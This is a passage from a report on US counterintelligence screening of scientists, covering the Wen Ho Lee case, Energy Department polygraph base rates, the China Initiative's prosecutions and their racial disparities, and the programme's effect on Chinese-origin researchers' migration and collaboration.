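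Two days later, the FBI opened a full investigation of the couple and nobody else. An FBI supervisor who later read the report called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

Robert Vrooman, the former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said publicly that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. One document seemed to support him. In June 1995 the department's investigator had proposed starting with citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the warhead's design, because intelligence agencies believed that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. Bellows's team found that nobody carried out this step. The investigators compiled lists of people who had access to W-88 information, had travelled to China or had hosted Chinese visitors, but never made a separate list of Chinese Americans. The team found no racial bias. *Lee Not Targeted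 Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported that this finding contradicted what other officials had said.

The lists are good evidence against the claim that investigators looked only at Chinese Americans. They don't settle whether the method was fair. A search that starts from contact with a country will tend to pick out people whose families came from it, even if no one intends it, and Chinese American employees were probably more likely than their colleagues to visit China or host its scientists. The inquiry's report named 20 employees of Lawrence Livermore, the other main design laboratory. Eight of them were born in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, including one born to American diplomatic staff.

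### What Lee did, and what the FBI missed

Lee had seriously broken the rules. He later admitted in court that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a restricted weapons file onto a portable tape, Tape L, and had kept the tape outside the secure area, knowing that he wasn't allowed to. In 1997, while the FBI was investigating him, he made another, Tape N. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* describes this as one of the most significant downloads of critical nuclear weapons secrets.

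The FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1994 onwards, because he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Poor legal advice and poor communication with the Energy Department hindered a search. The FBI also insisted at first that Lee keep his access to secrets, so that he wouldn't realise he was under investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the department to stop considering the investigation when deciding on Lee's access, but the department left his access unchanged until December 1998. For almost the whole investigation, Lee could enter a vault that held 50,000 classified documents.

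Investigators therefore spent years examining Lee's travels and acquaintances while he copied weapons files at his desk. An access-based measure, such as an alert when someone moves classified files onto an open network, would probably have exposed the copying even if no one had suspected him.

Lie detector tests added to the confusion. A contractor tested Lee on 23 December 1998, and officials believed he had passed, but the department's polygraph manager and the FBI both later rejected that reading of the charts. The FBI tested him again in February, and on 5 March 1999 he agreed to a search of his office, which eventually led to the prosecution. On 7 March FBI agents interrogated him and made threatening references to electrocution. Los Alamos dismissed him that month.

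### Indictment, solitary confinement and apology

Prosecutors charged Lee on 10 December 1999 with 59 felony counts. The Congressional Record (2000) breaks them down: 39 alleged that he had mishandled restricted data with intent to injure the United States and give a foreign nation an advantage, ten that he had unlawfully obtained defence information, and ten that he had wilfully kept it. Each of the 39 carried a possible life sentence. None of the 59 counts accused him of giving secrets to China.

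Judge James Parker refused bail that month, after prosecutors persuaded him that releasing Lee under any conditions would endanger the country. At the time, Lee was in solitary confinement except for one hour a week, when he could see his family. Parker asked the government to look for ways to make his confinement less harsh, and was disappointed by how slowly it responded. In August 2000, with more information, he ordered Lee's release, which the government continued to oppose.

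According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee pleaded guilty on 13 September to one count of unlawfully keeping Tape L. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Lee swore that he had never given the tapes to anyone. He agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days and to explain how he had disposed of seven tapes.

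Parker thought 278 days was not an unjust sentence for the offence and that Lee had faced some risk of conviction at trial. But he told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions of his detention, and that top officials, especially in the Justice and Energy Departments, had "embarrassed our entire nation". He then apologised for the way the executive branch had held him.

*Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* explained the deal as a chance to find out what had happened to the nuclear design and source codes Lee had copied. Attorney General Janet Reno said in remarks published by the Department of Justice that investigators had already learned some new things. The aim was legitimate, but it's harder to reconcile with the detention, since Lee's lawyer had offered on the day of the indictment to have him explain the missing tapes under a polygraph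 test. Prosecutors disputed the judge's account of why nothing came of the offer, and said the lawyer had withdrawn it.

Lee's case plausibly discouraged Chinese American scientists from working at the laboratories, but its effect on Asian American recruitment is poorly documented, with more evidence from protests than from recruitment figures. Asian American academic groups called on scientists to boycott the laboratories in 2000, and an Energy Department task force on racial profiling reported in January of that year. Parker ordered the government to produce material related to the task force's report for Lee's claim of selective prosecution, but the plea ended the case first. Any fall in applications would also be hard to attribute to Lee's treatment alone, because the laboratories began screening staff with lie detectors at about the same time.

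### The polygraph programme

Until 1999 the Energy Department used the polygraph only to investigate particular incidents. The suspicions about China led to a new screening programme, which Congress soon widened well beyond what the department wanted. Cumming recounts that the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, tried in December 1999 to limit screening to 800 people after laboratory staff protested. Congress expanded the programme again the next year.

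A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions than to control questions as a sign of deception. In a criminal inquiry the examiner can ask about a particular event, but screening has no such event, so the questions have to be general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone without authorisation. A physicist who once said slightly too much at a conference may not know how to answer that truthfully.

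Congress told the department to take account of a National Research Council review, which was released in October 2002 but dated 2003. The reviewers measured the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All of the studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four imitated screening. The reviewers concluded that, for people not trained to beat it, the test could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". They thought accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower, and that a spy whose handlers had trained them might be able to defeat the test.

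They also noted evidence that truthful people may react the same way liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. A Chinese American weapons scientist taking the test soon after Lee's arrest could have been in both positions.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The reviewers used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000, ten of them spies, to show what these limits mean for screening. They assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which they considered better than anyone should expect from a polygraph. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A strict threshold fails people on weaker signs of deception than a lenient one does.

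| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02 percent | 0.08 percent |

The third row follows from Bayes' rule. Let *S* mean that a person is a spy and *F* that the person fails the test. We can count the spies who fail in two ways, by starting from all the spies or by starting from everyone who fails:

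P(*S*) × P(*F* given *S*) = P(*F*) × P(*S* given *F*).

Dividing both sides by P(*F*) gives the chance we want:

P(*S* given *F*) = P(*S*) × P(*F* given *S*) / P(*F*).

Everyone who fails is either a spy or innocent. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, then P(*F*) = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*, which gives the formula used earlier for any imperfect screen. At the strict threshold, that formula gave a probability of about 0.005 that someone who fails is a spy. At the lenient threshold, *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and *f* from 0.16 to 0.0039, so the probability is 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.0039), or about 0.049.

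Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. Failing it multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is 5 at the strict threshold and about 51 at the lenient one. The ratio would have to be 999 for an employee who fails to have an even chance of being a spy. A test that caught eight of the ten spies would then fail only eight innocent employees, instead of the 1,598 in the table.

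Passing isn't very informative either. At the lenient threshold, someone who passes has a 0.08 percent chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1 percent for an untested employee.

The department's rules offered a second test to anyone whose first result left questions open, but most of the people who failed both would still be innocent. Suppose examiners used the strict threshold both times and the second test's errors were independent of the first's. About six spies and 256 innocent people would fail twice, so about one in 41 of them would be a spy. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because someone whom the questions make anxious the first time is likely to be anxious again. The reviewers pointed out that doctors who screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test can usually follow it with a more accurate one, and that nothing comparable exists for the polygraph.

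### Why the Energy Department kept it

The Department of Energy first proposed to leave its polygraph rules unchanged. *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (April 2003) argued that the reviewers had weighed benefits and drawbacks by their own values, whereas Congress had told the department to focus on minimising disclosures of classified information. It also argued that even a lenient test would identify some people who shouldn't have access. And with the country at war in Iraq, officials didn't want anyone to think they were relaxing controls on nuclear secrets.

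That September, the Deputy Secretary of Energy made a fuller case to the Senate in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (McSlarrow, 2003). He testified that other agencies' polygraph tests had exposed job applicants whom foreign governments had sent to infiltrate those agencies. He said employees had also admitted during tests to passing secrets to foreign intelligence officers or planning to spy. He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators check without assuming it is true.

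The admissions are the best argument for the polygraph, because the base-rate problem hardly affects them. If someone confesses to meeting a foreign intelligence officer, investigators can check the story even if the test itself is unreliable. But McSlarrow gave no figures for how many spies the tests had exposed or how many innocent people they had put under suspicion. Confessions also depend on people believing that the machine works. In 2000 the Redmond Panel, a group of experts convened by the House intelligence committee, called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence but found that many laboratory scientists took a very negative view of it. Scientists who doubt the machine probably fear it less and so have less reason to confess.

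The comparison with anonymous tips is weaker. A tip is usually about something a particular person allegedly did, and tips arrive a few at a time. The strict threshold would give investigators 1,606 leads at once, nearly all false, when they had failed to follow up the few they had in Lee's case.

McSlarrow took the false positives seriously and regarded the loss of a good scientist as a danger to national security. He recommended cutting compulsory screening from more than 20,000 people to about 4,500 with access to the most sensitive information, and never denying anyone access because of a test result alone. About 6,000 others would face random tests, which the National Research Council had judged were probably a stronger deterrent than predictable ones. At the strict threshold's error rate, the smaller programme would wrongly flag about 720 people instead of 3,200. But a person who failed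 would be no more likely to be a spy than under the larger programme, unless spies were more common in the smaller group.

Some laboratory managers responded to the 2003 proposal by warning about morale and recruitment, according to the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). Those regulations ended general screening without specific cause. From then on, employees took the test only if a review of their records raised unresolved questions about foreign ties, if another agency required it, if they were randomly selected, or if investigators were looking into a particular incident. Cumming reports that the department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007.

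The new rule spared most employees, but testing people because of their foreign ties probably put a larger share of the remaining burden on immigrants and their families. An AI company could not easily adopt either version of the rule, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally restricts private employers' use of polygraphs to screen job applicants. The law lets the federal government test the staff of some of its contractors, including those with access to top secret information.

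## The China Initiative's prosecutions, 2018–2022

Wen Ho Lee and the employees whom the Energy Department polygraphed had access to weapons secrets. Under the China Initiative, the Justice Department also prosecuted university scientists who had few secrets to steal. It convicted several thieves and one serving Chinese intelligence officer, but about half of its cases against academics failed.

### How the programme began

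Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, Sessions (2018) cited a US Trade Representative report that China had sponsored the hacking of American businesses for more than a decade. He said the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, but three people since the start of 2017. It was also prosecuting five cases of trade secret theft allegedly meant to benefit the Chinese government. These figures count prosecutions, so they may reflect more spying or just more interest in prosecuting it.

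Sessions also announced an indictment over the alleged theft of memory-chip technology, worth up to $8.75 billion, from Micron, an Idaho company. A former Micron manager had allegedly arranged the theft after joining UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was working with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Fujian Jinhua went to trial, and a judge acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved its part in the theft.

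The Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of trade secret cases had some connection to China. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, Kim (2021) found that 46 percent of defendants charged with either offence between 1996 and 2020 had allegedly stolen for someone in China, 42 percent for an American person or business, and only 1 percent for Russia. In both sets of figures, China was by far the largest foreign beneficiary of the thefts that prosecutors knew about.

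John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, led the programme. He worked with senior officials from the FBI and the Criminal Division and with five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. The first of its ten goals was to identify priority trade secret cases, and the second was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as university researchers whom China might draw into passing on technology. In April 2020 Demers told Politico he expected each of the 93 US attorneys' offices to bring at least one case, according to *How US scheme to catch Chinese spies in American corporations and labs*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the South China Morning Post.

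A target like that gives prosecutors in a district with no spies a reason to bring any China-related case they can find, and grant applications were an obvious place to look. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, warned more than 10,000 institutions about foreign infiltration and urged them to check their applications more closely. An omission on a form is also quicker to document than a theft. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Boston and one of the programme's designers, said disclosure cases outnumbered trade secret cases because espionage takes longer to investigate.

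### How many cases there were

The Justice Department told Bloomberg that it had no definition of a China Initiative case, so everyone who counted the cases had to choose one. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* starts from the list on the department's website, which had 71 prosecutions in June 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* includes narrower figures that the department gave reporters that August. Queen's 2021 Law360 article, *'Overheated'*, counts only academics. MIT Technology Review built its own database by matching press releases to court records and adding cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed, as described in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021).

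| Who counted | When | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department website | June 2021 | Prosecutions it chose to list, some older than the programme | 71 prosecutions |
| Justice Department, for reporters | August 2021 | Economic espionage, trade secret and academic fraud cases brought or resolved since November 2018 | 28 cases |
| Law360 | September 2021 | Academics under indictment | 23 people |
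| Bloomberg | Late 2021 | Listed indictments announced or unsealed since November 2018 | 50 indictments |
| MIT Technology Review | December 2021 | Listed cases, plus others that officials had acknowledged | 77 cases, about 150 defendants |

Most of the differences between the counts come from their definitions. Bloomberg started with about 70 listed cases and set aside 20 that were older than the programme. MIT Technology Review added cases to the list, which is probably why its total is the highest. The department's 28 were nine economic espionage cases, seven trade secret cases and 12 cases of fraud on universities or funding agencies, so that count excludes export, hacking and visa fraud cases. Queen found nearly twice as many academics as the department, partly because he included five visiting scientists charged with visa fraud and two academics accused of economic espionage.

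Internal Department of Justice emails show that the department was also careless with its official figures. It reported four convictions for academic fraud, but two were of a married couple who had admitted spending grant money on themselves. Officials had left the couple off the website because that conduct had nothing to do with national security. The website did list a man who had financed turtle smuggling, but the department removed him after a reporter asked why he was included. The department also told reporters about four convictions in economic espionage and trade secret cases, although its list shows convictions in six such cases by that date.

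Staff removed failed cases from the list. A press officer said the department avoids publicising allegations that a court has dismissed. This is fair to the defendants, but the remaining list made the programme look more successful than it was.

None of the counts include people whom the FBI investigated but never charged. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, told Congress in April 2021 that it had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases with links to the Chinese government. The department said in its emails that an FBI investigation may be purely for intelligence, and that the department didn't track how many of these cases it closed without charges. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of the people investigated were false positives.

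### Results for each kind of case

The Department of Justice's (2021) case list, last updated on 19 November 2021, is the clearest record of outcomes. The table below sorts the list's main prosecutions by offence and adds back seven researchers whom staff had removed from it. The last row leaves out people who also faced charges such as smuggling or acting as Chinese agents.

| Kind of case | Position in November 2021 |
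|---|---|
| Spying inside the US government | Four former officials sentenced to between 40 months and 20 years, a fifth awaiting trial |
| Trade secrets and economic espionage | Convictions in seven cases, the rest unresolved |
| Illegal exports | Convictions in five of seven cases |
| Hacking | Seven indictments, no convictions |
| Research integrity | 18 people: four convicted, seven cleared, seven unresolved |

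The most serious convictions were those of four former officials, but prosecutors had charged all four before the programme began. Prosecutors also did well in the export cases, perhaps because goods leave a paper trail. These cases involved items such as military raiding craft and chips that could guide missiles, and the longest sentence was over five years. The hackers were mostly in China, where American police couldn't arrest them. The indictments still put the accusations on record, and the European Union and other governments condemned Chinese hacking after the indictment of July 2021.

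The trade secret cases most resemble what an AI company faces, because the employers had tried to keep the stolen material secret. In one, a married couple took research on childhood diseases from an Ohio hospital to sell in China, and both went to prison. In another, a scientist stole information worth more than $1 billion from an American oil company. Bloomberg found that most of the economic espionage cases involved people seeking profit or a better career, with no sign that the Chinese state had directed them. Lelling replied that the line between public and private is blurred in China, where the government may be able to take what it wants from a company. An employer loses much the same either way, but the motive affects which thefts it can prevent, because someone planning to found a start-up may have no contact with a foreign intelligence service for investigators to discover.

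The research integrity cases got worse for the department after November 2021. By the end of 2024, courts had thrown out or prosecutors had dropped every charge against nine of the 18 defendants. Eight others had at least one conviction that stood, and the remaining defendant had left for China in 2019. None of the eight stood convicted of stealing secrets, and two stood convicted only of tax offences.

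Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, received one of the longest sentences, 37 months in prison, after admitting that he made false statements about his ties to China on a grant application. The judge relied on an NIH official's sworn statement that the omission irrevocably tainted all of Zheng's research, which Zheng's colleagues strongly disputed. The dispute mattered because prosecutors often described undisclosed ties as multimillion-dollar frauds, and it was hard to see what the NIH had lost if the research was sound.

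### Xu Yanjun and Charles Lieber

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, gave a talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu met him there under a false name, and the engineer received a payment. The FBI then persuaded the engineer to stay in contact with Xu under its direction. Xu asked him for information about the company's composite fan blades and for a list of the files on his work laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer.

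A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. He received 20 years in prison, but the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. The case was strong because prosecutors had Xu's own requests for particular secrets, and the engineer could explain them. As with the Soviet rings in Berkeley and Chicago, following a foreign officer worked better than screening large numbers of scientists. But Xu had already been in custody for seven months when the China Initiative began.

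Charles Lieber, a nanoscientist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was the programme's best-known academic defendant. Prosecutors alleged that Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and $1.5 million for a laboratory. He concealed this from NIH and the Defense Department, which funded his work at Harvard. Jurors watched a recorded FBI interview in which he admitted taking cash from the Chinese university, and they could check his story against tax returns and a foreign bank account. In December 2021, after deliberating for less than three hours, they found him guilty of making false statements and of tax offences.

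Thomas (2022), in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, thought Lieber's trial showed a man who had been cavalier about his work in China and his dealings with investigators, more than someone who had set out to exploit American institutions. In April 2023 a judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of home confinement. The conviction held but didn't keep his expertise out of China, where he took a full-time post in 2025 at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

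### Why the other academic cases failed

To convict someone of wire fraud, prosecutors must prove a scheme to get money or property by deception. For a false statement to a federal agency, they must prove that the person knowingly said something untrue and that it was "material", meaning it could have influenced a government decision. A professor's unreported tie to China doesn't alone prove either offence.

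Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was arrested in January 2021 on charges of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department. A year later, the department told prosecutors that its 2017 grant application hadn't required him to disclose the affiliations, and that they wouldn't have affected its decision. Prosecutors, who could have asked the department before arresting him, then dropped the case. MIT's president had also explained that one of the supposedly hidden relationships was a collaboration the university had arranged.

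Chen turned down a deal that didn't require a guilty plea because he feared it wouldn't clear his name. He could afford to fight partly because MIT paid for his defence. In contrast, the University of Tennessee dismissed Anming Hu (Axios, *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, 2022) and took him back only after his acquittal.

The FBI first noticed Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian engineer, through an agent's Google search. Agents investigated him for two years and found no espionage. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding a part-time post at a Chinese university from NASA, which by law can't fund Chinese government institutions. Hu's employer, the University of Tennessee, had told staff to report outside income above $10,000, and he had earned $3,000 in China. His first trial ended with a hung jury. In September 2021 the judge acquitted him, concluding that there was no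 evidence Hu knew NASA's rule applied to Chinese universities and that NASA had not been harmed. The judge also criticised the FBI for telling the university that Hu was a spy when agents knew he wasn't.

In August 2019, Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, became the first professor indicted under the programme. The FBI learned of him through a co-author who had quarrelled with him over credit for a paper, demanded $310,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". The judge found that agents had left out facts about this unreliable informant when they applied for a search warrant, but she let prosecutors use the evidence from the search. It included emails that prosecutors said contained a contract to teach at Fuzhou University. Tao's lawyers argued that he had only discussed a job there.

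In April 2022 a jury acquitted Tao of half the fraud charges but convicted him of the others and of making a false statement to his university. In September the judge threw out the remaining fraud convictions because prosecutors couldn't show a scheme to deprive the funding agencies or the university of anything of value (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). She later sentenced him to time served for the false statement. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned that conviction too, because prosecutors hadn't shown that what he told the university could have affected any federal funding decision. By then he had spent almost five years fighting the charges and had lost his job.

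The five visa cases failed for a different reason. In 2020 prosecutors accused Chen Song, Juan Tang, Xin Wang, Kaikai Zhao and Lei Guan, all visiting researchers from China, of hiding military service on their visa applications. Several had worked at hospitals or universities run by the People's Liberation Army, which employs thousands of doctors in a civilian branch. Two FBI analysts wrote in April 2021 that many of these doctors wouldn't regard such work as military service. They called the visa question an "unreliable indicator" of hidden military ties and an even weaker sign of technology transfer.

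Tang's lawyers received the analysts' report just before her trial. In Guan's case, another internal report concluded that the visa investigations probably had minimal impact on technology transfer, and that only two of the cases were possibly linked to trade secrets. Agents had retrieved a hard drive that Guan threw into a dumpster, and prosecutors charged him with destroying evidence. The drive turned out to be a duplicate, and his supervisor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the FBI that Guan had worked only with public data.

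In July 2021 prosecutors dropped all five cases within two days, explaining that the defendants' time in custody already exceeded their likely sentences. Two defendants had spent more than a year in jail. Using the visa question to find spies had the same base-rate problem as using the polygraph.

### Evidence of racial disparity

Kim's study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, is the most detailed attempt to test whether prosecutors treated Asian defendants differently. It covered 276 people in 190 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, which created the offences of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Court records don't normally state race, so Kim's team inferred it from names, classifying 137 defendants as Western, 104 as Chinese and 25 as other Asian. The team treated everyone as an American citizen unless an indictment or press release identified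 them as foreign.

The team then counted defendants as possibly innocent if a court acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if their only conviction was for an offense such as lying to investigators. That group included 11 percent of defendants with Western names, 25 percent of those with Chinese names, and about a third of Asian Americans.

The higher failure rate of cases against people with Asian names is better evidence of bias than the number of Chinese defendants, which could have risen because Chinese organisations were recruiting more thieves. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should fail about equally often in each group, so the difference suggests that they brought weaker cases against people with Asian names. But those cases may also have been harder to prove. Of the defendants charged with economic espionage itself, 81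 percent were of Chinese descent, and that offence requires proof of a foreign government connection. Having witnesses and documents in China may also make a case harder to prove.

Some of the study's other results are less reliable. Defendants of Chinese descent received an average of 27 months in prison, compared with 12 for those with Western names, but Kim couldn't control for the value of what they stole. Defendants of Asian descent were about five times as likely to be denied bail, but this comparison is based on about ten people, because judges released 249 of the 276 defendants and another 17 never appeared in court. The difference in publicity is more reliable because it is based on larger numbers, with the department issuing press releases about 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names.

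Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* summarises a second study, which found a similar pattern. Defendants of Chinese heritage faced more charges on average, and courts dismissed or rejected more of their cases, but those found guilty tended to receive harsher sentences.

Neither result is strong evidence about the professors. Kim's sample includes only 52 defendants from the Trump years, and it leaves out most research integrity cases because they didn't involve the Economic Espionage Act. The study also can't measure the scale of the threat from China, as Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University, pointed out in comments reported by MIT Technology Review. Kim found that only 3 percent of the alleged thefts were from academic or government research institutions. Investigators may have missed some thefts there, but universities also have fewer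 secrets to steal.

As in Wen Ho Lee's case, investigators started from ties to China, which probably produced some of the disparity. Lieber's conviction shows, however, that the programme's defendants were not all of Chinese origin.

### The case for the programme

Even the programme's critics mostly accepted that the thefts were real. In *Criminalizing China*, Lewis argued that the threat was real but that the department had framed it badly. John Hemann, who prosecuted the Micron case and later defended Chen Song, agreed that China had cultivated sources at American research institutions. He thought officials had prosecuted scientists as a shortcut because diplomacy had failed.

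Deterrence was the main argument for prosecuting professors who hadn't stolen anything. In CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*, former officials said they wanted to stop academics from hiding ties that China could later exploit. Lelling said more bluntly in 2020 that "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people aware of the problem. The threat of prosecution probably made researchers more careful about their disclosure forms, but it is much less clear that it prevented theft, because a spy can fill in a form correctly and still copy files.

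Demers also cited the roughly 1,000 Chinese researchers who left the country after the visa arrests, and the department believed that PLA agents were among them. Some may have been agents, but the FBI's own analysts doubted that a PLA affiliation revealed much about a researcher's intentions, and innocent researchers who had seen colleagues arrested would also have had good reason to leave.

Nondisclosure was a real problem. The National Science Foundation funds much of American basic research, and in 2021 its inspector general told Congress that research security took up more than 60 percent of her office's caseload. She also described researchers who had tried to evade questions. By then her office's investigations had led to 24 grant suspensions and 16 terminations. These penalties protect public money without requiring prosecutors to prove a crime, and funders can reverse them if they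 are mistaken.

Nathan Charles, a former prosecutor who worked on the Hu and Tao indictments, thought the department had been too lenient. He wanted to charge both men as agents of a foreign government, because the Chinese Communist Party sets the research priorities of Chinese universities. His superiors overruled him. Even the lesser charges failed, so the heavier ones probably would have too.

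### Why the department ended it

By February 2022, at least nine of some 20 academic prosecutions had ended in dismissal or acquittal, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Trump's targeting of Chinese academics likely will not last after DOJ review*. Two months earlier, Lelling himself had called for the department to shut down parts of the programme to avoid needlessly discouraging scientific collaboration.

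Matthew Olsen, who had replaced Demers, announced the end of the China Initiative on 23 February, after a review of about three months. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he acknowledged that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create the impression that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He worried that this would alienate communities that the Chinese government also targeted, and that fear of prosecution was damaging American science. He wanted a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

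Olsen still allowed prosecutions of academics but made them harder to bring. His division would supervise these cases and assess the evidence of intent, materiality, and a connection to national or economic security before deciding whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures and resolved any inquiry by their funder would be less likely to face charges. A serious check on materiality would have stopped the case against Chen before his arrest, and probably the one against Tao.

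The new policy didn't end the cases already in court. Tao's trial began the following month, and in September Zhengdong Cheng, a former professor at Texas A&M University, pleaded guilty to making false statements to NASA. He agreed to accept a sentence of 13 months, which he had already served, and to repay a grant of $86,876.

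## What the China Initiative did to migration, collaboration and research output

Prosecutors charged roughly 150 people under the China Initiative, while tens of thousands of scientists of Chinese origin work in the United States. So any damage the programme did to American science came mainly through a chilling effect, meaning people giving up lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment. There is good evidence that scientists with ties to China lost funding and influence after 2018. The evidence that the crackdown drove large numbers of them out of the country is much weaker, because departures had been rising for years before it began.

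### Counting departures

The most widely quoted departure figures come from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that became a journal article in 2023. The team used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers that records each author's institution. They selected authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames and used Google Maps to find each institution's country. They counted an author as having left the US if the author's first paper had a US address and the author later published from China without one. They dated the departure to the year of the first paper after the last one with a US address.

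| Year | Engineering and computer science | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | Social sciences and others | All moves to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 149 | 131 | 13 | 370 |
| 2014 | 138 | 239 | 280 | 34 | 691 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 57 | 1,062 |
| 2019 | 202 | 468 | 430 | 73 | 1,173 |
| 2020 | 244 | 495 | 423 | 53 | 1,215 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 75 | 1,490 |

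The method misses some people, such as women who changed their surname on marriage, and it can't distinguish immigrants from American-born scientists with a surname like Chen. It may also count people as leaving who didn't move that year, such as scientists already working in China who gave up a second post at an American university. Such dual affiliations fell sharply in this period. The 2021 figure is the least certain, because someone who published only from China that year may have used a US address again in 2022, after the data end.

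News reports give two very different totals for 2021. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that at least 1,400 scientists had switched from American to Chinese institutions, which matches the 1,415 in the table's three science columns. The published article has a higher figure, 2,621, because it counts scientists of Chinese descent who left for any country. Stanford SCCEI reports that departures under this broader definition rose from 900 in 2010 and totaled 19,955 over the 12 years. According to ICAS, a think tank on US–China relations, 67 percent of those who left in 2021 moved to China, or about 1,760 people. That still exceeds 1,490, probably in part because the published figures include Hong Kong with mainland China.

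Neither total is large compared with the number of Chinese scientists who stay. About 5,700 Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and more than 80 percent of such graduates have usually stayed in the United States. So even in 2021, the new graduates who stayed probably outnumbered the scientists who left for China by about three to one.

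### Fear and the intention to leave

Xie and colleagues also designed a survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the forum's 55 members and 11 professional associations forwarded the survey to Chinese American academics. The team analysed 1,304 responses, about 95 percent of them from tenured or tenure-track academics. Nobody knows how many people received the link, so the response rate can't be calculated.

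People upset by the China Initiative had more reason to answer the survey, and they knew its purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35 percent of respondents but only 18 percent of a roughly comparable group in census data.

The survey's best-known result is that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States. That figure combines the 51 percent who felt unsafe with the 21 percent who were unsure. Asked why, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, so the Justice Department wasn't the only source of fear. Of all respondents, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 65 percent worried about working with colleagues in China.

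Fewer respondents had considered changing what they did. Among those who had ever held a federal grant, 45 percent had thought about not applying for more. Of the respondents who wanted to avoid grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. After the cases against Chen and Anming Hu, this fear was reasonable. Sixty-one percent of respondents had thought about leaving the country, although 89 percent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

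Two other surveys from 2021 have known response rates. One, run from the University of Michigan, got responses from 32 percent of the members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities. Fifty-nine percent of respondents didn't feel safe. Twenty-eight percent had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34 percent of the forum's full sample, and about 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46 or 47 percent in the forum's survey.

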